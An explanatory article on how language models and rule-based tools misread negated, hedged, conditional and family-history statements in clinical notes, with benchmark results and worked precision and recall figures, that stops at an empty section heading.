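# How large language models mishandle negation, ambiguity and missing context in clinical text, and what this means for patient safety

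## What do negation, ambiguity and missing context mean in a clinical note?

A clinical note is the record that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes of a visit, a hospital stay or a test. Much of it is free text in hurried shorthand, and a good part of that text describes symptoms the patient does not have, diseases that are only suspected, drugs the doctor may prescribe later, or illnesses in the patient's family. Clinicians include these details on purpose, because the absence of a symptom can rule out a disease and a relative's illness can change what a doctor looks for.

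Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now process clinical text in several ways. AI scribes record consultations and draft the notes. Other products summarise long records before appointments, extract diagnoses and drugs into databases, search records for relevant passages, or answer questions from clinicians and from patients reading their own files. In any of these tasks, a model can identify the right disease but misstate whether the patient has it, because it missed a word such as "no", "possible" or "mother".

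### One sentence taken apart

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, gives an example of a single line that contains several such statements. It begins with "patient denies chest pain, sister had MI at 45" and ends with the plan, "will consider statin if lipids remain elevated".

"Denies" is jargon and doesn't imply that the patient is lying. It means that someone asked about chest pain and the patient said no. Chest pain is therefore a negated finding, meaning a symptom, sign or disease that, according to the text, the patient does not have. "Sister" shows that the next item is about another person. The sister had the MI (myocardial infarction, a heart attack), and the clinician notes it because a heart attack that early in a close relative raises the patient's own risk. "Will consider" describes a tentative plan. Nobody has prescribed the statin,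 a cholesterol-lowering drug, and "if" means that even considering it depends on a later blood test. The only current abnormality is that the patient's blood fats are high, which the clinician never states outright but implies with "remain elevated".

A program that only collected medical terms would wrongly record chest pain, a heart attack and a statin for this patient, and could easily miss the high lipids. An LLM is more likely to write a fluent sentence that drops one of the qualifiers. Changing "will consider statin" to "statin started" is an example of hardened uncertainty, in which a possible, planned or optional item becomes a definite, completed or ordered one.

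### Assertion status

Researchers record these differences with a label called assertion status, which marks a condition mentioned in the text as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, past, or about a relative. Much later work builds on the six-label scheme from a 2010 competition for language-processing software, held by i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside, a US research programme) and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Entrants had to give each medical problem in a set of hospital notes one of the six labels. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) describes one of the entries and gives each label's share of the 18,550 problems in the test set. The example phrases below come from *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025).

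| Label | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient has it | "the patient became hypoxic" (short of oxygen) | 70.2% |
| Absent | The patient does not have it | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 19.5% |
| Possible | The clinician suspects it | a stroke "likely embolic" (from a travelling clot) | 4.8% |
| Hypothetical | It may arise later | tablets for "p.r.n. pain" (pain, if it comes) | 3.9% |
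| Conditional | It arises only in certain circumstances | "short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 0.9% |
| Not the patient | Someone else has or had it | "Mother suffer MI in her 50's" | 0.8% |

These labels are less distinct in practice than they look in the table. Kim and colleagues note that the i2b2 guidelines count allergy-related problems as conditional, which makes sense because a penicillin rash appears only if the patient is exposed to penicillin. Stinard uses seven classes, including one for family history and another for the patient's own past ("former smoker"). That scheme also has a conditional class, but its example is "if febrile, start antibiotics". That patient may never have a fever, whereas the patient in the i2b2 example does get breathless on the stairs. Kocaman and colleagues found conditional and hypothetical so hard to tell apart that they dropped the conditional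 label when they trained an LLM for the task, and merged the two when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their software library offers up to 12 categories, including "planned" and "suspected". A reader should therefore check how each study defined "conditional" before comparing their scores for it.

In the example sentence, chest pain is absent, the heart attack is family history and the high lipids are present. The statin has no i2b2 label because that scheme covers only medical problems. Stinard's scheme also covers drugs.

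### Ambiguous statements and missing context

An ambiguous statement has more than one reading. Abbreviations are the usual cause. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate, and "history of MS" in a referral letter could mean at least two of these. Whole phrases can also be ambiguous. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, found "no vomiting without having the cough" in an emergency department report and listed it among phrases that even humans struggle to classify as negated or not. The patient apparently vomits only when coughing, so neither "present" nor "absent" fits well.

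Ambiguity differs from uncertainty, though the two are easy to confuse. A clinician who writes "possible pneumonia" is unsure of the diagnosis, but the meaning is clear, and a faithful summary keeps the word "possible". "MS" is ambiguous because it can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. A faithful summary expands it only if the right meaning is clear from the rest of the record, and otherwise leaves it as "MS".

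Even a clearly worded note can lack context that a clinician needs to make a decision. For example, a note might begin "28-year-old woman, sharp lower abdominal pain since this morning". A clinician cannot safely decide what to do next without knowing whether she is pregnant. If she is, the pain might come from an ectopic pregnancy, one growing outside the womb, which can kill.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, define missing context and expressly distinguish it from ambiguity. Applied to a patient, their definition is based on every complete description of her that fits the note. These descriptions might differ, for example, in whether she is pregnant or has had her appendix out. If the right answer is the same for all of them, it is known despite the gaps. If at least two answers remain possible, the problem is underspecified. For their clinical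 test cases, Huang and colleagues took decision trees from guidelines and textbooks and withheld the last few findings on the path to a diagnosis or treatment, so they knew exactly which facts a model would have to ask for.

The definition is useful because every note leaves out nearly everything about a person, and most of the gaps do no harm. A patient in anaphylaxis, a severe and sudden allergic reaction, needs adrenaline whether or not anyone knows what set it off. This case is determinable because no possible value of the missing information could change the decision, and a model that asked about the trigger first would only cause delay. The model does need to ask about the woman with abdominal pain, because rereading her record won't reveal whether she is pregnant. The ambiguity of "MS" is different, since the rest of the record may well show what it stood for.

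### Recorded absence and silence

A note that says "No allergies" records an answer, but a note that doesn't mention allergies could mean either that the patient has none or that nobody asked. The difference matters most when prescribing, and bodies that set rules for medical records account for it. NICE, which advises the health service in England, tells clinicians in its guideline *Drug allergy* (2014) to document one of three statuses: "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health data, has separate codes for "No known allergies" and "No information about allergies" in its *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*.

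A change request to HL7 about US Core, its American standard, opposed using the same code for a patient who reported no allergies and a patient nobody had asked, even where a separate status field told the two apart. The reason given was that software or a person might skip or misread that field, and the mistake could harm someone. The reviewers accepted the request with modifications, by 22 votes to none.

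Assertion status cannot capture missing information, because the label attaches to a mention and missing information has none. The 2008 i2b2 competition on obesity and related diseases had a class for unmentioned diseases, which the 2010 scheme lacks. In its review of earlier work, *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* lists the competition's four classes as present, absent, questionable and unmentioned.

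Databases can lose a negation that a clinician recorded. Stinard points out that OMOP, a common format for research databases, leaves negated conditions out of its table of conditions. A visit at which the patient "denies chest pain" therefore looks the same in that table as one at which nobody raised chest pain. Many of the search systems that supply LLMs with passages from a record also discard assertion labels, so "patient denies" and "patient has" can look alike.

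An AI scribe can record a negative finding that the visit does not support. If nobody mentioned allergies and the draft includes "no known allergies", that is a fabrication, meaning information that the source does not support. If the patient reported chest pain and the draft reads "denies chest pain", the error is a false denial, and the next clinician has no reason to ask again.

### Trigger words and their scope

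Software for detecting negation is much older than LLMs, and its failures show what makes the task hard. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, which works on sentences where another program has already marked the findings and diseases. NegEx searches for a trigger phrase such as "no", "denies" or "without", and negates a marked term if at most five words separate it from the trigger. Some triggers, such as "unlikely", negate the term before them instead. NegEx also ignores a list of phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacterium, and "not ruled out", which means a disease is still possible. In "no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", the single "no" correctly negates both cyanosis (bluish skin) and edema (swelling).

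A trigger's scope is the text it applies to, and NegEx's fixed five-word limit can make that scope too short or too long. When a list of denied symptoms runs past the limit, NegEx treats the last few as not denied. In "no cyanosis and positive edema", the scope extends too far, so NegEx negates a swelling that the patient has. Only 58% of the 24 negations triggered by "not" were correct. "This is not an infection" rules out an infection, but "this is not the source of the infection" presupposes one, and no simple word pattern separates "did not treat the infection" from "did not detect an infection". NegEx also had no label for doubt. Its designers had listed "versus" as a trigger, but all 16 of the resulting negations were wrong, because a phrase like "pneumonia versus bronchitis" names two possible diagnoses without ruling out either.

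ConText, the 2007 extension, applies the same method to time and to persons. By default, it treats every condition as affirmed, recent and the patient's own. A trigger such as "history" or "mother" changes the relevant value for the conditions in its scope, which now usually runs to the end of the sentence unless a word such as "but" or "presents" ends it sooner. In "denies headache but complains of dizziness", "but" ends the scope of "denies", so the program still treats the dizziness as affirmed. Time proved harder than negation. Chapman and colleagues found that "history" may refer to years of lung disease or to a few days of a blocked nose. Local habits also add work. When Afzal, Pons and colleagues (2014) adapted the tool to Dutch in *ContextD*, they had to write extra rules for family doctors who put a minus sign after a symptom, as in "fever-", to show that the patient did not have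 it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Studies of such tools, and of later LLMs, mostly report the same few scores. For one result from the ConText test, these can be worked out by hand. A physician marked 1,620 conditions in 90 emergency department reports. Eight of these conditions belonged to someone other than the patient. ConText found four of the eight and raised no false alarms.

- Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds: 4 / (4 + 4) = 50%. Medical papers often call it sensitivity.
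- Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are right: 4 / (4 + 0) = 100%. Its medical name is positive predictive value.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, or 67%. A plain average would give 75%; F1 stays closer to the weaker score.

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, would have hidden the problem. ConText got 1,616 of 1,620 right on this question, or 99.8%, but a program that assigned every condition to the patient would have scored 99.5%. The 50% recall is also uncertain because it is based on only eight cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 78%.

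Scores also depend heavily on the text. NegEx reached 77.8% recall and 84.5% precision on discharge summaries, while ConText, with much the same negation rules, reached 97% on both measures in the emergency reports. Chapman and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the type of document and partly to the narrower task, which covered only 55 conditions. The Dutch version of ConText had F1 scores of 87% to 93% on negation across four kinds of document, but only 26% to 54% on past conditions.

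Averages over several labels need the same suspicion. Kim and colleagues improved their classifier after the competition and report an F1 of 94.2% when they pool all the decisions, which lets the common labels dominate. The F1 falls to 79.8% when they average the six labels with equal weight. Recall was 54% for "possible" and 30% for "conditional". Their competition entry had labelled most of the conditional problems "present". These results are from 2011 and long out of date, but an LLM can also score in the nineties overall while mislabelling nearly half of the suspected diagnoses.

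## How often do language models misread a negated finding?

If a radiologist writes "no fracture", a good language model recognises the negation about 99 times in 100. Scores are much lower when a model has to use the negation, such as to answer a question about it or choose between "consolidation" and "no consolidation". But one of the lowest published figures comes from a test in which the model apparently never saw the negated sentence.

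### Short, explicit negations

The 99 in 100 figure comes from a hospital group in Taiwan. Its software highlights alarming words in radiology reports, such as "fracture", "tumor" and "infarct" (tissue that has died for lack of blood), and can page a doctor about them. If the software ignores negation, "no fracture" raises the same alert as a fracture. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could remove the negated passages first. They marked the negated passages by hand in 6,000 English-language reports from 2012 to 2022, which they had found by searching for 12 alert words. A second annotator marked 1,000 of the reports independently and agreed almost completely.

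They sorted the marked passages by how the radiologist had expressed the negation:

- Sentential negation uses an ordinary word such as "no" or "without", and made up 84% of the passages. In "Tibial shaft fractures without displacement", the shinbone is broken and only the displacement is absent.
- Symbolic negation, another 14%, is shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis" or "Dense MCA sign: No".
- Morphological negation sits inside a word, as in "Nontumoral lesion". It accounted for 0.7%.
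- The last 1% were speculative remarks that don't point to disease. After a scan with no sign of an infarct, for example, a radiologist may suggest an MRI "to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated".

The annotators labelled "cannot be excluded" as positive or negated depending on the context. In "acute infarct cannot be excluded", the two negatives leave the infarct possible, so the annotators grouped it with the positive findings, and the alert should go off. If the radiologist couldn't exclude a disease only because the patient had moved or the image was poor, they grouped it with the negations. The negated label therefore means "no reason for an alert", which is weaker than "absent". A research database that reused it would record that a patient does not have a disease when nobody could assess whether they had it.

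Each LLM received a prompt with ten worked examples and had to return the report with the negated passages deleted. A program then checked which alert words remained. Weng and colleagues compared the LLMs with BERT and two related models, all much smaller models that label text but don't write it. The 1,200 test reports contained 1,160 negated alert words, 982 of them sentential and 169 symbolic.

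| Model | What it learned from | F1 | Recall, sentential | Recall, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat (OpenAI) | Ten examples | 97.4% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Ten examples | 95.7% | 97.4% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | Ten examples | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| BERT | Human labels, 4,200 reports | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | Human labels, 4,200 reports | 98.4% | 99.3% | 96.8% |
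| ALBERT | Human labels, 4,200 reports | 98.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| BERT | GPT-5.3 Chat's labels, 4,200 reports | 94.9% | 99.0% | 66.1% |

The table omits the other two types because the test reports contained only nine alert words in speculative remarks and none with morphological negation. The comparison also has two biases. A radiologist refined the shared prompt on GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have favored that model over the other two LLMs. The small models were trained on thousands of reports from the same hospitals as the test reports, so their training covered local reporting habits. Their lead of about one point of F1 over GPT-5.3 Chat could easily disappear at another hospital.

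F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. The published recall and F1 together imply that GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 17 of the 1,160 negated words and wrongly deleted about 44 words that were not negated. For Bio_ClinicalBERT, the numbers are roughly 12 and 25. A missed negation causes a needless alert, but a wrong deletion can suppress the alert for a real fracture. Both models made wrong deletions more often, removing about 4% (GPT-5.3 Chat) and 2% (Bio_ClinicalBERT) of the words they should have kept.

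The models differ far more in time and cost than in their scores. GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and $21.80 to process the 1,200 reports, while ALBERT took 57 seconds and about one cent on a rented graphics card. But the small models need labelled reports first, and Weng and colleagues estimate that an expert would take 63 to 126 hours to label 4,200 by hand. GPT-5.3 Chat could label them for about $77, plus 6 to 12 hours of work on the prompt. They calculate that this is cheaper than labelling by hand wherever an expert earns more than $1.50 an hour.

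That calculation does not include the loss of accuracy. On average, small models trained on an LLM's labels scored about two points lower than those trained on human labels, even with large training sets. ALBERT was barely affected, but BERT's recall on symbolic negation fell from 96.8% to 66.1% when it was trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels, although GPT-5.3 Chat itself recognised 97.2% of those negations. A hospital that trains a small model this way has to test the small model itself, because the LLM's score is a poor guide to how well the small model will perform.

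*Prompting Is All You Need* (Zowalla and Wiesner, 2025) found a similar result a year earlier when it compared several open models with GeNeg, a rule-based program, on German discharge letters. Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, with 96.7% accuracy and an F1 of 96.2%, but was only slightly better than GeNeg. It took 5.9 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.005 for GeNeg, so a letter of 100 sentences would take about ten minutes.

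Some models do worse on German. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* tested a Mistral model and GLiNER, a small model that finds terms in text, on emergency notes without training either for the task. Both struggled with the more complex German negations, and a German BERT model trained on such notes clearly outperformed them.

Even very crude rules can work well on explicit negation. The rule in *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a chest X-ray dataset, has a fixed range much like NegEx's, but set at 50 characters. It correctly labelled 94 of 100 sentences that its developers had picked out as hard, and missed only the six in which the negation was out of range.

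Short negations are nearly solved, and these results suggest this is because clinicians reuse a few fixed phrases, the negating word usually stands close to the finding, and the program only has to attach a label. Double negatives such as "cannot be excluded" lack these advantages, because the reader has to combine two negations and the result is neither "present" nor "absent". The radiology test scored double negatives together with plain positive findings, so it is hard to tell from that test whether current LLMs handle them reliably.

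### Questions whose answer is "no"

A far lower figure comes from questions about clinical guidelines, where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got only 31.6% right when the correct answer was "no". Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, split 289 guideline documents from US insurers and professional societies into short passages. GPT-4o wrote questions from these, each with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-4o-mini answered 10,456 of the questions, including 1,450 whose correct answer was "no", and got 56.3% right overall.

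According to one guideline, adding dry needling (pushing thin needles into tight muscles) to physical therapy for chronic neck pain "provides no added benefit". GPT-4o-mini answered that it does. Wang and Chen attribute such errors to misread negative statements and report that double negatives made the problem worse. Their methods section makes this explanation doubtful, because the model received only the question in the basic test. They added source text only for a separate set of questions about systematic reviews. GPT-4o-mini was apparently answering from memory, in which case it can't have misread the guideline.

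Most of the wrong answers weren't reversals either. GPT-4o-mini answered "no evidence" to 751 of the 1,450 questions and "yes" to 241, so about 17% of its answers indicated a benefit where the guideline states there is none. The distinction between "no" and "no evidence" matters because "no" means that trials have shown a treatment to be useless, while "no evidence" means that nobody has tested it properly. But people draw the distinction inconsistently. When human reviewers checked a sample of the benchmark's answers, much of their disagreement came from how one of them separated the two.

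Results for newer models are incomplete. Wang and Chen also put the guideline questions to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3, but they report how often the two models agreed (66.8%), not how many "no" questions each got right. In their test of 8,530 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical trials, GPT-5 got 65% of the "no" questions right and GPT-4o-mini got 40%, again without the source text.

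When the models could read the relevant abstract, GPT-4o-mini's score across all three answers rose from 60.3% to 91.6%, and GPT-5's rose from 67.8% to an estimated 93.2%. The GPT-5 figure is extrapolated from 500 questions the model had previously got wrong. Most of the failures in the basic test therefore probably came from gaps in knowledge. The published results don't include a separate score for the "no" questions with the abstract supplied, which would show how much misreading remains.

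Statements of no benefit still seem to cause errors. Wang and Chen read GPT-5's explanations and found that it sometimes treated a phrase like "no significant" as proof of a negative result even though the numbers were positive. In other cases it turned a non-significant difference between two operations into a plain "no".

A statement such as "no added benefit" is harder to interpret than "no fracture" because it is less obvious what the negation applies to. The statement compares two groups of patients, and both may have improved. A model has to work out that the negation applies only to the difference between them. It then has to match the finding to a question that may be worded quite differently, without mistaking "not shown to help" for "shown not to help".

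### Denied symptoms that turn into symptoms

Even when a model correctly reads that a patient denies a symptom, a later step can lose the denial. In *NSIDDx*, Singh (2026) built a system that suggests diagnoses and ran it on 750 published case reports. The system first used Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to sort each patient's symptoms into those present and those denied. A second program then matched every phrase to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard list of signs and symptoms. If it found no exact match, it chose a term with a similar embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

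Singh found 26 cases in which this process turned a denied symptom into a positive term, which then counted as evidence for a disease. "DENIED: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis. "DENIED: pain" became "Pain insensitivity", a rare condition in which people cannot feel pain, and "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance. If each case came from a different report, the error affected 3.5% of the reports. The error rate per denial is unknown, because Singh doesn't say how many denials the program processed.

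Embeddings, which represent text as numbers, are a likely cause of these errors, since a statement and its negation share nearly all their words and often get nearly the same numbers. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and N. (2026) encountered this problem when they used embeddings to search the biomedical literature for passages that contradict a claim. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct passage always tops the list and 0.5 if it always comes second. The embedding search scored 0.023, the same as if the first correct passage always came about 43rd.

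The language model in Singh's system also made up denials of symptoms. One case report described a 64-year-old woman with sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. The model listed seven symptoms as denied, including cough, fever and weight loss, but the report had ruled out only palpitations. AI scribes also make this kind of error.

The six invented denials changed the result. To score a disease, the system adds 1 for each expected symptom that the patient has, subtracts 1 for each one that the patient denies, and divides by the number of expected symptoms. Symptoms that nobody recorded count as 0, so leaving those six unrecorded would not have lowered the score. Sarcoidosis, the correct diagnosis, scored −0.024 and ranked last by this method, although the language model had put it first in its own list. After a researcher removed the invented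 denials, the score rose to 0.073.

### Negated answer options

Some of the worst results come from models that interpret medical images. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed such models a chest X-ray and asked which of three findings was present. If the X-ray showed consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), the options would be "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and another finding. "No consolidation" is wrong because it contradicts the image and doesn't name a finding that is present.

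On 235 such questions, Google's MedGemma-4B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B each chose the negated option 153 times (65%). Their accuracy was 31.5% and 30.2%, slightly below chance for three options. The larger MedGemma-27B chose the negated option 105 times and OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times, while LLaVA-Med, another medical model, never did. A repeat with 135,754 questions gave almost the same rates for the two smaller models, so the small sample doesn't explain their results. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the test included none of the leading models of 2026.

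To measure how much of this is due to the word "no", Fang and colleagues replaced the negated option with an ordinary wrong answer in 210 of the questions. MedGemma-4B's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 56.7% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 30.0% to 46.2%. The negated option had clearly caused some of their errors, but both models still got about half the questions wrong without it, presumably because they often couldn't recognise the finding. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.7%, which points to trouble with the images rather than with negation.

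Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the reversals from 153 to 122 for MedGemma-4B and to 57 for Qwen2.5-VL. On questions about which finding was absent, the same instruction seemed to make LLaVA-Med much worse, with contradictions rising from 42 to 446 out of 507. However, the scoring rule for those questions was odd. When the correct answer to "which finding is absent?" was "edema", it counted "No edema" as a contradiction, although many doctors would say that to mean edema was absent.

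Fang and colleagues also tried a simple repair, in which a small program changed "No consolidation" to "Consolidation" if a model chose it when the question asked for a present finding. This raised accuracy to 96.6% for MedGemma-4B and 95.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, which shows how many of the errors were reversals. But the finding was present in every one of these questions, so the swap could never be wrong. It would be unsafe as a general fix, because in a patient with clear lungs it would turn a correct "No consolidation" into a false diagnosis.

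A cleaner test would change only the wording, keeping the image and the finding the same. *NAST* (2026) describes a question set built this way with the help of two radiologists, in which "no cardiomegaly" (no enlarged heart) in one version becomes "normal heart size" in the other. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions would come from the negation.

Models, including some fairly recent ones, also struggle with negated questions outside medicine. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When Claude Sonnet 5 answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 40% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and ranged from 37% to 71% across all eight models. Models repeated the original answer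 more often when they were more confident of it.

The gap between 40% or more here and 1% or 2% in the radiology reports is probably too large to be explained by odd wording, even though hardly anyone would ask what is not the capital of Spain and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. A model can label "no fracture" just by detecting the "no", but to answer a negated question it has to identify the original answer, reject it and find another that fits. A doctor who asks "which of these drugs has she not tried?" needs the model to do the latter, and a high score on labelling doesn't show that it can.

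### Errors per report

Even 99% accuracy leaves many reports with an error, because a single report can contain many negated findings. If a report has 12 of them, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time with independent errors, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.99^12, or 88.6%. The remaining 11.4% of such reports would contain at least one error. That share would be 13.5% with GPT-5.3 Chat's 98.8% recall on sentential negation, and 1.2% with 99.9% accuracy.

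Most of the Taiwanese radiology reports contain fewer than twelve negated findings. They averaged about three marked passages each, although one passage can negate several findings. A clinic note that lists every symptom the patient denied can easily contain twelve.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. A single "denies" often governs a whole list, and a model that loses track of it may get every symptom on the list wrong. Gemma 4 recognised 97.4% of sentential negations but only 81.5% of symbolic ones, so its errors would be concentrated in the reports of radiologists who often write "(–)". Weng and colleagues examined 29 errors made by a small model trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels and found them in only 22 reports, which weakly suggests clustering. Errors scattered at random over 1,200 reports would almost never coincide that often, though reports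 with many alert words also offer more chances for error.

Clustering of errors changes how many reports are affected but not the total number of errors. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 reports with 12 negated findings each will contain about 120 errors. If no report has more than one error, they affect 120 reports, the maximum. If the errors are independent, they affect 114. If the model always gets a report's findings either all right or all wrong, only 10 reports are affected, but each has all 12 findings reversed. The 11% is therefore close to the worst case for the share of reports with an error, and the real share is probably lower.

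Further errors can occur when software combines many notes into one record per patient. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026) used a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to find complications of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The model's F1 score for narrowed bowels, fistulas and abscesses was 90% when scored by note but 66% when scored by patient.

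The researchers also tested a rule-based program that gave each patient the most severe label found in any of their notes, so one false alarm was enough to mark someone as having a complication. Its precision fell from 84% per note to 48% per patient. Accumulated errors don't explain all of the decline, because the reviewers who set the correct answers for whole patients could consult the full chart. But when a record keeps the worst label from dozens of notes, a model that misses a negation in just one of them can give the patient a false complication.

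## What do models do with uncertain or ambiguous clinical statements?

Language models are worse at recognising a suspected disease than an absent one. In a 2025 comparison on hospital notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89% on absent conditions but 69% on possible ones. The best models trained specially for the task scored over 97% on absent conditions but no more than 79% on possible ones. Part of the difficulty is that the notes are ambiguous even to doctors, who disagree about what hedges and abbreviations mean.

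### Scores for each assertion class

The comparison comes from Kocaman and colleagues, who all work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells clinical language software. They tested their own models and several rivals on the notes from the 2010 i2b2 competition. GPT-4o received only a prompt. The other two models in the table, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a classifier built on BioBERT, were trained on the competition's training notes.

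| Class | Test items | GPT-4o | Trained Llama 3.1 | Trained BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | 93.7% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Absent | 2,594 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Possible | 652 | 69.2% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 67.7% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Conditional | 148 | not scored | not scored | 59.0% |
| Not the patient | 131 | 80.5% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Weighted average | | 90.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% |

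GPT-4o's average looks respectable because present and absent conditions make up 89% of the test. If the test's five classes counted equally, GPT-4o would average 80.0%, compared with 91.3% for the trained Llama model.

The comparison favours the company's models in two ways. Unlike GPT-4o, they were trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same guidelines as the test. GPT-4o also received altered text, because the licence for the notes forbids sending them to a cloud service. Kocaman and colleagues disguised the personal details and medical terms before sending the text to GPT-4o, which may have left some sentences that make little medical sense.

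The testers probably left out the conditional items instead of merging them with the hypothetical ones as stated, because GPT-4o and the Llama model each labelled 12,444 items, exactly 148 fewer than the full set.

None of this explains the results for "possible", since even the models with every advantage did badly on it. Commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft scored 65.9% and 58.3%, although they were tested only on terms they had found in the text themselves.

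### Plans, relatives and dates

A discharge letter may tell a patient to come back "if fever or shortness of breath develops". A program that ignores the "if" would record two symptoms the patient doesn't have. GPT-4o scored 67.7% on such hypothetical conditions, 23 points below the trained Llama model. The size of the gap suggests that much of the task is learning the competition's conventions. For example, the i2b2 rules class the pain in "p.r.n. pain" as hypothetical. But a patient sent home with opioid tablets may well already be in pain, so a model that answered "present" would lose a mark for a reasonable reading.

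Models do even worse on conditional statements. The best score was 59.9%, from an older type of neural network, and a classifier designed to learn from few examples scored 29.3%. The i2b2 labels cover only medical problems, so these scores don't measure how often a model turns "consider a statin" into a prescription. This kind of error also occurs in notes drafted by AI scribes.

Mistakes about relatives' conditions can harm patients. If a note records that a woman's mother had breast cancer at 41, a model that assigns the cancer to the patient gives her a false history, and a model that omits it hides an inherited risk. GPT-4o scored 80.5% on this class, well below its score for present conditions, but the class has only 131 items, so a few difficult sentences could shift the result noticeably.

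The i2b2 labels don't cover vague timing, so the comparison doesn't measure how well LLMs handle it. Rule-based software such as the Dutch version of ConText did poorly on past conditions. A doctor estimating the risk of a blood clot in the lung needs to know whether the patient had surgery in the past four weeks, and "recent surgery" could mean last week or months ago. If the record contains the date of the operation, a model can supply it. Otherwise it should keep "recent", because any date it added would be made up.

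### Hedged diagnoses

Radiologists often hedge, especially about some important diagnoses. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which annotators had marked every finding as definite or tentative. About 15% of all findings were tentative, but the share was 1% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 49% for pneumonia.

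Of the 439 mentions of pneumonia, 32 were recorded as present, 193 as absent and 214 as uncertain. A model that recorded the uncertain mentions as present would raise the number recorded as present from 32 to 246.

Rabaey and colleagues then tested whether LLMs can tell a strong hedge from a weak one. They collected 42 common phrases, including "likely", "may" and "cannot be excluded". They gave Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and MedGemma pairs of sentences with the finding blanked out, and asked which sentence expressed more certainty that the finding was present. Six doctors judged 50 of the same pairs of phrases. On average, their choices matched Claude's on 75% of the pairs and GPT-4o's on 80%, while random guessing would match on 50%.

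The doctors agreed with one another somewhat more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). With two equally common answers, that corresponds to agreement on about 86% of pairs. The models therefore rank hedges roughly as doctors do, but with more mistakes. The test involved no rewriting, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a summary would keep the hedge.

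The same work helps explain why "possible" is such a difficult label. Rabaey and colleagues used the models' comparisons to place each tentative finding on a probability scale, which they anchored with estimates from two radiologists. Hedged mentions of pneumonia ranged from 10% to 87%. "Possible" has to cover that whole range, and at the upper end it differs little from "present". Even when the label is correct, it doesn't show whether the diagnosis is unlikely or probable.

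Some clinical statements express uncertainty without words such as "possible" or "likely". *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report that found "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level". A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, and the lobar arteries are among the larger ones. The radiologist has ruled out a clot there but not in the smaller branches. A program that reads only "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" would record the disease as absent.

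Liu and colleagues had models sort such reports into definitely positive, definitely negative and probable. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, reached an F1 of 87% when the prompt included worked examples. Two much smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, reached 63% and 54%. But only 6 of the 35 test reports were "probable", and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5 was 71% to 100%. The test is too small, and its models are too old or too weak, to show how a leading model would handle "to the lobar level".

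### What "possible" and "probably" mean to a model

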